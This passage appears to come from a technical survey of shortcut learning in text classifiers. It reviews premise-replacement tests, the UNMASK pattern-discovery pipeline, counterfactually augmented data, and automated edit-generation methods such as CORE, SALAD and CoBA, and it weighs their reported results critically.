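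Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They take a pair that the classifier has labelled entailment or contradiction and replace the premise with a random one from the same dataset. The correct label is now almost always neutral, so a classifier that keeps its old answer is probably ignoring the premise. Twelve networks trained on MNLI changed between 47% and 82% of their answers.

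A strong correlation in the data did not reliably predict this behaviour. In SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about passages, networks given only the question do far better than chance. Yet networks trained on the full input changed their answer at least 97.6% of the time when given a random passage. Nearly all networks passed the test when the correlation was weak, but only some passed when it was strong.

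A classifier can pass this test and still rely on a shortcut. Elazar and colleagues point out that a classifier relying on word overlap will pass, because random pairs share few words. The method also needs a dataset where random pairs are unrelated. In SNLI, two captions about "a man" often seem to describe the same man, so "neutral" was correct for only 70% of the random pairs that Elazar and colleagues checked, and they dropped the dataset.

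### UNMASK: from a proposed pattern to a tested one

Ravuru and Srivastava combine the search for correlations with a test of the trained classifier. Their system, UNMASK, works as follows on MNLI:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or another listed negation. This produced 625 candidates.
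2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs the code where it doesn't. After the system had merged near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. A statistical filter computes an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ratio must be at least 1.5 and significant in one part of the sample, then again in a held-out part. The system keeps the ten patterns with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and precision.
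4. A screening step looks at pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The classifier must predict the pattern's usual label more often there than it does without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing the intended one. A pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

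The last step is a label-preserving edit used as a test. It confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Five of the ten show the range:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
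| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

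Both networks learned from the same data, so correlations in that data cannot explain the difference between them. The odds ratio also predicts the size of the effect poorly, since sharing more than two words has one of the lower ratios but the largest effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last row as a case where a high odds ratio did not lead to exploitation. This evidence is weak because only 27 edited pairs were available for the pattern, and the drop of 7.4 points is larger than for two of the patterns confirmed for BERT. It is fairer to count nine patterns as confirmed and one as undecided.

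A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edits kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. However, one published example replaces "neither" and "no one" in a hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepts this edit because "cannot" is not on its list of negation words, but the sentence still contains a negation. When several patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o also removes them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each one contributes.

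On sentiment, UNMASK confirmed no exploited patterns among the eight it could test on IMDb or the five on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. The IMDb patterns that passed the statistical filter were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with odds ratios of about 5. Removing these words while keeping the review's verdict changed the predicted probability by less than 1 point on average.

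The classifier may still use "superb", since a review that stays positive without the word must express its praise in some other way, which the classifier evidently picks up. IMDb may also still have shortcuts, because all ten candidates were sentiment words. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic and style are hard to write as true-or-false code. UNMASK would miss the kind of bias that Zhou and colleagues found for music on IMDb.

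### Using the patterns to rebalance training

For each pattern, the same code can sort the training data into two groups per label, one with the pattern and one without. Sampling equally from these groups makes the pattern equally common under every label, so it no longer helps predict the label.

On CivilComments, all ten selected patterns counted as exploited, and six of them contained identity terms such as religions or ethnic groups. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on the balanced groups, leaving out one pattern that had failed a stricter test. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 13 points to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% published for the same method with hand-labelled identity groups. Average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%.

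Retraining the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points and did not make the classifier more robust. BERT gained 12.6 points on HANS when it was trained together with a second model that received only the patterns as input, with more weight on rare combinations of pattern and label. The same method raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of its accuracy under standard training.

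Much of this gain is possible with a simpler method. Without the extra weighting, UNMASK's patterns raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%, while the ten words with the highest mutual information raised it to 60.5%. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.7% with the patterns and to 84.0% with the words. The word-list result comes from a single training run, and UNMASK's runs varied by about 4 points, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

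The search made a clearer difference on CivilComments. The top ten single words there were all insults, with no identity terms. Even with word candidates filtered by UNMASK's statistical test, retraining the last layer reached only 68.2% in the worst group. But the ranking depends on the training method, since the plain word list did better than UNMASK's patterns with the two-model method (69.3% against 66.0%).

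The stricter, edit-based test added little here. Retraining BERT's last layer with all ten patterns gave 70.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 71.8% without the one pattern that failed the test. This difference is smaller than the variation of 2 to 3 points between runs.

### What the training data cannot settle

None of these methods can identify from the training data alone which predictive features will still be useful in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds nothing to what the core features provide during deployment, but the developer may not have deployment data yet.

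A second dataset helps only if it lacks the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this is rare when both datasets come from similar annotation procedures, as SNLI and MNLI do.

Every method therefore relies on some outside judgement. Zhou and colleagues chose concepts that they thought should not affect sentiment. UNMASK instructs GPT-4o to propose only patterns that are not essential to the task, and uses a second language model to check whether an edit has kept the label. The judgement is easier in NLI because no property of the hypothesis alone should determine the label.

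Toxicity has no such rule. On CivilComments, derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, even though the comments were supposed to remain toxic. UNMASK treats these words as a shortcut, just as it does the names of religions. Many moderators would consider them relevant to the label, and a classifier trained to ignore them could miss comments that are toxic mainly because of the insult.

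## Human edits that flip the label

People can usually turn a negative film review into a positive one even if they could not list the shortcuts in a set of reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used this ability to build the first training set of label-flipping edits. The noise experiments on IMDb described earlier used the same reviews.

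### What the editors did

The editors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each one saw a text, its label and a new target label. Their instructions were to make a small number of changes so that the new label was accurate, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The last instruction matters most for shortcuts. Without it, an editor could replace a complaint about a horror film with praise for a romance, which would preserve the correlation between genre and label.

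For sentiment, the researchers dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two editors rewrote each review. Over four weeks the researchers read every edit and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable edit. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers kept one edit, chosen at random if both were acceptable. They used 1,707 of these pairs of original and edited reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

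The editors changed ratings and added sarcasm as well as swapping adjectives. One turned the "worst ever scenes" in a sports film into the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?" When two editors revised the same review, they mostly changed different words. Both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. Many different small edits can evidently reverse a review's verdict, but the dataset contains only one edited version of each review.

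For NLI, editors revised 2,500 SNLI pairs. For each of the two labels a pair did not already have, they made one edit to only the hypothesis and another to only the premise, giving four edits per pair. In one pair, the premise describes an older man with glasses, and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. Editors changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral.

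Three other workers then judged the label of each edited pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and settled the rest themselves. They kept an original only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set has 6,664 edited pairs, made from 1,666 originals. *PairCFR* (2024) counts 9,064 edited pairs across all three splits.

In pilot studies, editing a review took about five minutes and editing an NLI sentence took about four. The researchers paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per verification, and spent $10,778.14 in total. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports a cost of about $0.80 per example, the price of one edit plus one verification. Dividing the total by the 11,504 edited texts in the final datasets gives about $0.94, presumably because many edits and verifications did not lead to a text that the researchers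 kept.

### Why "horror" and "romance" stop predicting sentiment

A linear classifier trained on the original reviews gave "horror" one of its most negative weights and "romantic" one of its most positive. It also gave large weights to "will", "my" and "script", which express no opinion.

Adding the edits cancels these correlations. If 70 of 100 horror reviews are negative, 70 of their edited versions are positive, so "horror" is equally common under both labels in the combined data. "Romance" loses its positive weight in the same way.

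On their own, the edits contain the same shortcut in reverse, as the linear classifier's results show:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| 1,707 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 |

Kaushik and colleagues write that editors never change the irrelevant words on their list. This is slightly too strong, because "even" is on the list and is also among the words editors most often removed and inserted, but the general pattern holds. When the researchers deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, three simple classifiers trained on the remaining text still labelled 58% to 60% of ordinary test reviews correctly. The unedited text therefore weakly predicts the label, though BERT, at 49.2% accuracy, did not learn to use it.

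A classifier that can distinguish edited reviews from originals could keep treating "horror" as negative in originals while treating it as positive in edits. Training would then do little to reduce its reliance on the word. BERT distinguished the two kinds of review 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. High accuracy on both kinds therefore does not prove that the shortcut is gone, and reviews from other sources are a better test.

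### Results on sentiment, and two ways to compare

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. The Amazon reviews cover six product categories, such as appliances and magazines.

| Training reviews | IMDb originals | IMDb edits | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 87.4 | 82.2 | – | – | – |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| 1,707 originals and 1,707 edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
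| 19,000 originals | 93.2 | 88.3 | – | – | – |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edits | 93.2 | 93.9 | – | – | – |

Adding 1,707 edits to 1,707 originals raised in-distribution accuracy from 87.4% to 88.5%, a gain of 1.1 points. Adding 1,707 more originals instead would have raised it to 90.2%, 1.7 points higher than with the edits.

A size-matched comparison replaces originals with edited examples, so both training sets are the same size. It suits a developer deciding what to collect next, provided that an edit costs as much as a new original. An added-on comparison adds the edits to all the originals, so the training set grows. It suits a developer who already has a labelled dataset and wants to know whether edits would improve it, but any improvement may come simply from having more data.

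Adding the edited reviews to 19,000 originals left BERT's in-distribution accuracy at 93.2% and raised its accuracy on edited reviews by 5.6 points. None of the four other classifiers lost in-distribution accuracy either. This is encouraging, but the edits made up only about 8% of the training set, and the study did not report how the classifiers trained on it performed on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp.

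With training sets of the same size, the loss of 1.7 points amounts to about eight of the 488 test reviews, so chance could explain much of it. Three of the other classifiers were slightly more accurate in distribution when trained with edits than with the same number of originals. The study therefore gives little evidence that edits seriously reduce in-distribution accuracy for film reviews.

In size-matched comparisons, BERT gained 5.1 points out of distribution on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp. Only one of the fifteen combinations of classifier and test set got worse, by less than a point. However, these test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, so a classifier could gain by predicting the more common label more often.

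Kaushik and colleagues repeated the tests with balanced labels in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon, from 72.6% to 82.8% on Twitter and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp. The three other classifiers in the new tests also improved on every set. Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting classifier, gained only 4.3 points on Amazon, compared with 15.7 in the unbalanced test, so some of the original gains probably came from the label proportions.

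*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) found a similar pattern on other tasks. Classifiers trained with edits did better out of domain and had mixed results in domain.

### Results on SNLI

The cost in distribution was larger for NLI. The table again shows BERT's accuracy:

| Training pairs | SNLI originals | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
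|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

In the size-matched comparison, training with edits lowered accuracy on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5% and raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points. Edited premises are the harder test for a classifier that relies on the hypothesis, because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. On this test, BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs still scored well below the classifier trained with edits, though it scored higher than that classifier on edited hypotheses.

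With the edited premises added, each original hypothesis appears in the combined training set with three premises and a different label for each, so a classifier can't predict the label from the hypothesis's wording. A recurrent network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on original SNLI pairs after training on 8,300 originals and 44.0% after training on the combined set. After training on the edits alone, it scored 32.4%, slightly below the 34.7% from always choosing the most common label.

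The edits weakened the hypothesis shortcut, but the study tested its NLI classifiers only on SNLI pairs and edits of those pairs. Crowd workers following the same instructions wrote both the training and test edits, so the gain on edited premises may partly come from training on the same kind of edit.

### The challenge: new pairs work as well as edited ones

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing test. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

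- the 8,300 pairs of the combined set, originals and edits together
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn afresh five times
- the 1,700 originals from which the editors had worked.

They trained on each dataset 20 times with randomly chosen settings and compared median accuracy on about 20,000 MNLI validation pairs.

The combined set did no better than a same-sized set of ordinary pairs. It did beat the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits were useful as additional data.

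Huang and colleagues suggest that variety of wording explains this. They counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set and found 21,500 in the originals, 42,500 in the combined set and 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. An edited pair repeats most of an existing pair, so it adds less new language than a freshly written one. The counts are consistent with the combined set ranking above the originals, but they can't show that variety caused it. If variety is the explanation, the ordinary pairs should also beat the combined set.

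The researchers also tested the classifiers on diagnostic sets that target particular weaknesses. Training on the combined set and training on the ordinary pairs gave similar results on most of these, except one that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The phrase leaves the correct label unchanged, but it misleads a classifier that treats negation as a sign of contradiction. On this test, training on the combined set did worse than training on either the ordinary pairs or the 1,700 originals alone. Adding edits had therefore made the classifier less robust, which is a more damaging result than a tie on MNLI. The researchers guessed that the editors had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He later confirmed this by counting labels in the edited pairs.

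### What an edit costs

If edits are cheaper than new examples, a size-matched comparison understates their value, because the same money buys more edits. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) centred their study, *More Bang for Your Buck*, on this point. Crowd workers edited questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, changing up to four words to reverse the answer. They kept editing until a trained RoBERTa model assigned the new answer low confidence. Other workers then checked the results. This turned about 4,000 questions into about 17,000.

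Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit cost $r$ units. If each new question comes with $c-1$ edits, a budget $b$ pays for $C$ such clusters, where

$$b = (1 + (c-1)\,r)\,C$$

With three edits per question, a budget of 1,500 buys 375 clusters (1,500 questions in total) when $r = 1$ and 750 clusters (3,000 questions) when $r = 1/3$. Without edits, it buys 1,500 questions regardless of $r$.

When an edited question cost as much as a new one, the two kinds of training data performed about equally well on two of three test sets. When an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question ($r = 0.6$), training with edits improved robustness to small expert-written changes by 9% and accuracy on questions from another dataset, MultiRC, by 4.5%. Khashabi and colleagues estimate the true ratio at about a third, since their edits cost $0.20 each and a new question might cost $0.60. They assumed the $0.60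 based on typical rates because they did not know what BoolQ's questions had cost.

Evidence from NLI, however, suggests that editing does not save time. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020) compared five ways of collecting pairs, some based on editing and others on free writing, and all took annotators three to four minutes per prompt. Huang and colleagues rely on this result to conclude that paying crowd workers for edits as training data has no obvious value. A yes-or-no question may be quicker to edit than an NLI pair, because the editor can often reverse the answer by changing a single detail. Edits in the 2020 dataset took four to five minutes each, which is not quick by the standard of either task.

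Khashabi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on all of BoolQ, with and without the expanded set added. Adding it lowered accuracy on ordinary BoolQ questions from 86.1% to 85.5%, but raised accuracy on MultiRC from 70.3% to 78.8% and on the expert-written changes from 71.1% to 76.4%. The last two test sets are small, with 260 and 339 questions, and the training set also grew considerably. Still, gaining 8.5 points on another dataset while losing 0.6 on the original is about what a developer with an existing dataset would hope for.

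### What the disagreement turns on

The positive and negative results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kaushik and colleagues found out-of-domain gains for sentiment, while Huang and colleagues tested only NLI. Both found that adding edited examples to their originals helps. They differ on whether edits are better than the same number of new examples, which could depend on several factors.

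One possible explanation is the choice of test set. A classifier that stops using film genre probably loses little accuracy on Amazon or Yelp. But MNLI shares many of SNLI's shortcuts, so a classifier that had stopped using them could score lower there even if its reasoning had improved. This is a fair objection to using MNLI as the main test, but it can't explain the negation result, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and training on the edits still hurt performance.

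Edits also make up half of the combined film reviews but four fifths of the combined SNLI pairs. When matched for size with an all-original set, the combined set therefore has half as many independent texts for sentiment and a fifth as many for NLI, which may be why the in-distribution loss was larger on SNLI. This cannot be the full explanation, because Khashabi and colleagues found rough parity at equal cost with three edits for every new question.

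The result also depends on the classifier. Joshi and He repeated the size-matched test on MNLI with two networks. BERT scored about the same with ordinary SNLI pairs (59.7%) as with the combined set (60.2%), but RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, scored 73.8% with ordinary pairs and 70.0% with the combined set. In their experiments, the edits had an advantage only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. They attribute this to editors making a narrow range of changes, whereas each new original can add a different kind of label-relevant wording.

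The work needed to get a new original varies a great deal between tasks. Film reviews often come with a star rating, so thousands more labelled originals take almost no work to collect, and the 1,707 edits should be compared with all of them. On edited reviews, training with the edits was still much better: BERT scored 95.1% after training on 3,414 reviews that included edits, and 88.3% after training on 19,000 that did not. In NLI, someone has to write every new pair. If that takes no longer than editing an old one, the size-matched comparison is the right one, and it gives no reason to prefer edits.

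## Machine-generated edits that flip the label

Kaushik and colleagues spent more than $10,000 on about 11,500 human-edited texts. Five years later, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *COBA* that editing a dataset like IMDb with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, costs around $2. At that price, whether an edit costs as much as a new example is largely irrelevant, and the quality of the edits matters more.

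A program that replaces human editors has to find the words that determine the label, rewrite them and choose the correct label for the new text. Language models have made the rewriting easy, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still list finding those words and the quality of the generated text as problems.

### Antonym substitution

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) made their edits without a text generator. They fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each word a weight, and took the words with large weights as candidates for editing. Weight alone cannot identify the right words to edit, because shortcuts also have large weights. In their Kindle book reviews, for example, "free" had a weight of −1.41 because it often appears in negative reviews.

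They therefore looked for pairs of texts with opposite labels that are nearly identical apart from one candidate word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". The program removes the candidate word from each text and compares what remains, using vectors from BERT. If a word's best match has a similarity above 0.95, the program treats the word as label-relevant. The program selected 32 words for IMDb, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. Annotators who went through the whole vocabulary found 282 label-relevant words, so the program missed most of them.

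The program then looks up antonyms for the selected words and keeps those whose weight has the opposite sign. It replaces every selected word in a text with such an antonym and reverses the label. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive example with "interesting" in place of "boring". After the classifier was trained on the originals and edits together, the weight of "free" shrank to −0.92.

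The table gives logistic regression's accuracy in percent. The training sets contain 1,707 IMDb reviews and 10,000 Kindle sentences, with at most one edit added per original. The test edits are human-written.

| Edits added to training | IMDb originals | IMDb edits | Kindle originals | Kindle edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Antonyms, words chosen automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
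| Antonyms, words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

Wang and Culotta attribute the loss of accuracy on original texts to the classifier relying less on shortcuts, which still work on the original test set. That can't be the full explanation, because human edits also reduce this reliance and don't lower accuracy here. Bad edits probably account for much of the loss. For example, if a review calls a film "boring" and "a waste of money", and the program can replace only "boring", the edited review calls the film "interesting" and "a waste of money" but is labeled positive.

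In the size-matched comparison, with the combined IMDb set cut to 1,707 texts, the automatic method scored only 64.8% on original reviews, compared with 80.7% for human edits. Wang and Culotta put the effect of controlling for size at less than 4 points, but 64.8% is 9.4 points below the score in the table.

### Controlled generation, retrieval and distillation

Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a language model instead of a dictionary to generate edits. The user supplies a sentence and a control code that specifies the kind of change, such as negation, insertion or a change of wording. With the code for wording, Polyjuice changed "The movie is a mess from start to finish" to "It is a wonderful movie from start to finish".

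Polyjuice's control code sets the type of edit but not the label, so people still had to label every output. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) left Polyjuice out of their training experiments in *CORE* for this reason. They also found that Polyjuice's edits often followed a few patterns, such as adding "not" or substituting an antonym.

CORE tries to get more varied edits by showing the language model how other people have expressed the opposite view:

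1. Two BERT networks learn to give a text and its human-written edit similar vectors, and a text and its paraphrase dissimilar ones. The search therefore favours related sentences with the opposite label.
2. For each training text, the system searches about 8 million review sentences. A complaint about a "plain boring sequel" retrieves "The most delightful trailer ever".
3. The system reduces the retrieved sentences to a list of keywords.
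4. GPT-3 receives the original text, the keywords, the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their editors and four worked demonstrations. It writes the edit, which enters the training set with the opposite label.

Dixit and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa-base, a stronger successor to BERT. They added about 1,700 texts of each kind to the full IMDb training set, an increase of 7%:

| Added to IMDb | IMDb (in distribution) | SST-2 | Yelp | Twitter |
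|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.0 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| Amazon film reviews | 91.2 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 69.7 |
| Human edits | 91.3 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 91.1 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 75.9 |
| CORE edits | 91.2 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 78.1 |

In-distribution accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on SST-2 rose by 6.2 points. Retrieval helped on SST-2 and Twitter but not on Yelp, and even without retrieval GPT-3 did about as well as the human editors.

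Retrieval mattered more for NLI. Adding 9,500 CORE edits to MNLI raised accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 72.6% and left in-distribution accuracy at about 88%. The same number of GPT-3 edits without retrieval lowered accuracy on HANS to 64.4%. Dixit and colleagues attribute the drop to repetitive edits. Given the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", GPT-3 alone wrote "My taxes are not $135", while CORE wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". An automatic count gave 1,400 negation edits without retrieval and 691 with it. Huang and colleagues had suspected that the human editors of SNLI also made repetitive edits.

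CORE often gives its edits the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 40% were mislabeled. This did little visible harm on IMDb, where 1,700 edits with that error rate would mislabel less than 3% of the combined training set. It could do much more harm in a small training set.

DISCO (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adds a filter. A large language model generates many candidate edits for NLI, and a teacher model trained on the task discards those that fail its check. A smaller student model then trains on the rest, which is a form of distillation. COFFEQA (2026) extends the approach to question answering, which has no fixed list of labels for a teacher to choose from.

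Newer methods have largely dropped the dictionaries, control codes and trained retrievers. An instruction-following model can now produce a usable edit from a short prompt, so recent work focuses on choosing which parts of a text to change, checking the edits and training on them.

### SALAD: one edit, from prompt to training

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) pairs each training text with two others, one with the opposite label and one with the same label. One of its examples is the positive review "For an inexpensive chili it is good, and well worth the buy."

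The system first selects which parts of speech may change. It deletes all words of one part of speech at a time from the training texts and measures how much an ordinary classifier's accuracy falls. On IMDb, deleting nouns lowers accuracy by 4.4 points, adjectives by 2.5, verbs by 2.4 and adverbs by 1.0, while deleting any other part of speech lowers it by less than half a point. The system treats a part of speech as label-relevant if deleting it lowers accuracy by at least one point.

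GPT-4o-mini receives a prompt that labels the sentence as positive and lists its label-relevant words, including "inexpensive" and "good". The instruction is to make the sentence negative by changing a few of those words and to preserve the rest as far as possible. The model returns "For an inexpensive chili it is not great, and not worth the buy."

The edited sentence goes into the training set as a negative example. No person or second model checks it, so the only basis for the label is the instruction in the prompt.

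The wording of the prompt affects how much context the edits keep. When Bae and colleagues asked only for a negative sentence, the edits kept 55% of the original wording. Asking for few changes raised this to 83%, and listing the label-relevant words raised it to 87%. Human edits kept 93%.

The companion with the same label is the original with some unimportant words blanked out, in this case "and". The system chooses different words in each pass through the data.

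Training then combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which compares distances between the network's internal vectors. For an original $x_i$, its blanked copy $x_i^{+}$ and its label-flipping edit $x_i^{-}$, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{CL} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[d(x_i,x_i^{+}) - d(x_i,x_i^{-})\right] + \alpha\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors, $m$ is the number of texts and $\alpha$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the average distance between originals and edits exceeds the average distance between originals and blanked copies by at least $\alpha$. The edit shares most of its words with the original, so the network can separate the two only by relying on the words that changed. For IMDb and NLI, this loss gets 90% of the total weight and the classification loss gets 10%.

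The part-of-speech test is flawed, though, because it measures which words the classifier uses, including any shortcuts it relies on. "Horror" is a noun, so SALAD would offer it to the language model as a word to change. The request for few changes is the main protection for the context.

### What SALAD gains, and what simpler methods gain

The sentiment experiments use RoBERTa-large and the 1,707 original reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, each paired with one GPT-4o-mini edit. The last column shows average accuracy across Yelp, SST-2, food reviews and tweets.

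| Training method | IMDb originals | IMDb human edits | Out-of-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 94.1 | 92.3 | 85.6 |
| Random word changes, same label | 93.6 | 93.7 | 90.4 |
| Human edits | 93.2 | 95.5 | 88.9 |
| CORE edits | 91.7 | 95.2 | 89.9 |
| SALAD | 93.8 | 95.9 | 92.2 |

SALAD gains 6.5 points out of distribution and loses 0.3 points in distribution, a loss that amounts to fewer than two of the 488 test reviews. On its face, this is close to ideal.

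But the method in the second row achieves nearly three quarters of the gain. It inserts, deletes and swaps words at random and replaces some with synonyms, without trying to flip a label or identify a shortcut. It even beats human edits on the out-of-distribution average. With so few originals, much of the benefit may come from having more training text, or more varied text. Label-flipping edits have a clearer advantage on the edited reviews, where the context suggests the wrong label.

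Contrastive training also contributes to the out-of-distribution average, which was 89.6% when Bae and colleagues added edits written with their prompt but trained in the ordinary way.

The NLI results are less encouraging. Each row shows RoBERTa-large trained on 1,666 SNLI originals plus that row's edits. The last column averages results on two "hard" MNLI test sets, made up of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

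| Training method | SNLI originals | SNLI human edits | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 87.5 | 69.9 | 73.6 |
| Human edits | 88.3 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| CORE edits | 64.7 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
| DISCO edits | 79.8 | 78.7 | 68.0 |
| SALAD | 88.4 | 80.9 | 74.5 |

Human, CORE and DISCO edits all lowered accuracy on MNLI. CORE's edits also lowered in-distribution accuracy by 23 points, although they had not reduced it when Dixit and colleagues added them to all of MNLI. The likely causes are that many of CORE's edits are mislabeled and that none are neutral pairs, since CORE generates only entailments and contradictions. A few thousand such examples can dominate a training set with 1,666 originals.

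SALAD also skips neutral pairs but avoids the drop in accuracy, though it gains only 0.9 points on MNLI. Ordinary training on edits from the same prompt gave 68.8% accuracy, well below training on the originals alone. The contrastive loss therefore made the edits slightly helpful rather than harmful on this task.

### CoBA: editing facts instead of words

Jin and colleagues argue that minimal edits add too little variety. Their system, CoBA, takes a text apart into short statements, changes some of them and writes a new text from the result. It works as follows:

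1. GPT-4o-mini converts the text into triples of subject, predicate and object. "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out) and (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).
2. Five classifiers, among them BERT and RoBERTa, each pick the five words that matter most to their prediction. Words that a majority picks count as label-relevant. The system treats words that only a minority picks as likely shortcuts.
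3. The language model rewrites the triples with label-relevant words to fit the new label, and the system keeps those with likely shortcuts.
4. The system shuffles the remaining triples, deletes a few and swaps gendered words.
5. GPT-4o-mini writes a new text from the triples, which gets the new label.

The vote is meant to filter out one network's quirks, such as BERT ranking "Nancy", from the name Nancy Drew, as the most important word in a film review. However, all five networks train on the same data. If "horror" predicts the label in that data, most of them could learn it, and the vote would classify a shortcut as label-relevant.

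The opposite mistake is also possible. In one negative review, the writer complains that a film's "time line is screwed up" and concludes that the film is worth watching, "but not great". The human editor changed the review to call the timeline accurate and the film "pretty great". CoBA changed the overall verdict to "great" but kept the complaint about the timeline. Jin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the new text lies closer to the boundary between the labels. But the new text also trains the classifier to treat "screwed up" as compatible with praise, which is unhelpful if the phrase is normally good evidence of a bad review.

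Jin and colleagues report that BERT-base's in-distribution accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDb, from 86.2% to 90.1% on SNLI and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. They do not report how many edits they added.

The MNLI result needs independent confirmation. Removing shortcuts should not raise in-distribution accuracy by almost 9 points, because the shortcuts work on the in-distribution test set. DeBERTa-base, a stronger model, reached at most 88.3% in Dixit and colleagues' MNLI experiments.

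The evidence on robustness is also hard to interpret. BERT-base's accuracy on human-edited IMDb reviews rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. But in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, BERT scored above 80% on such reviews without training on any edits, so most of the 35-point gain may reflect an unusually weak baseline.

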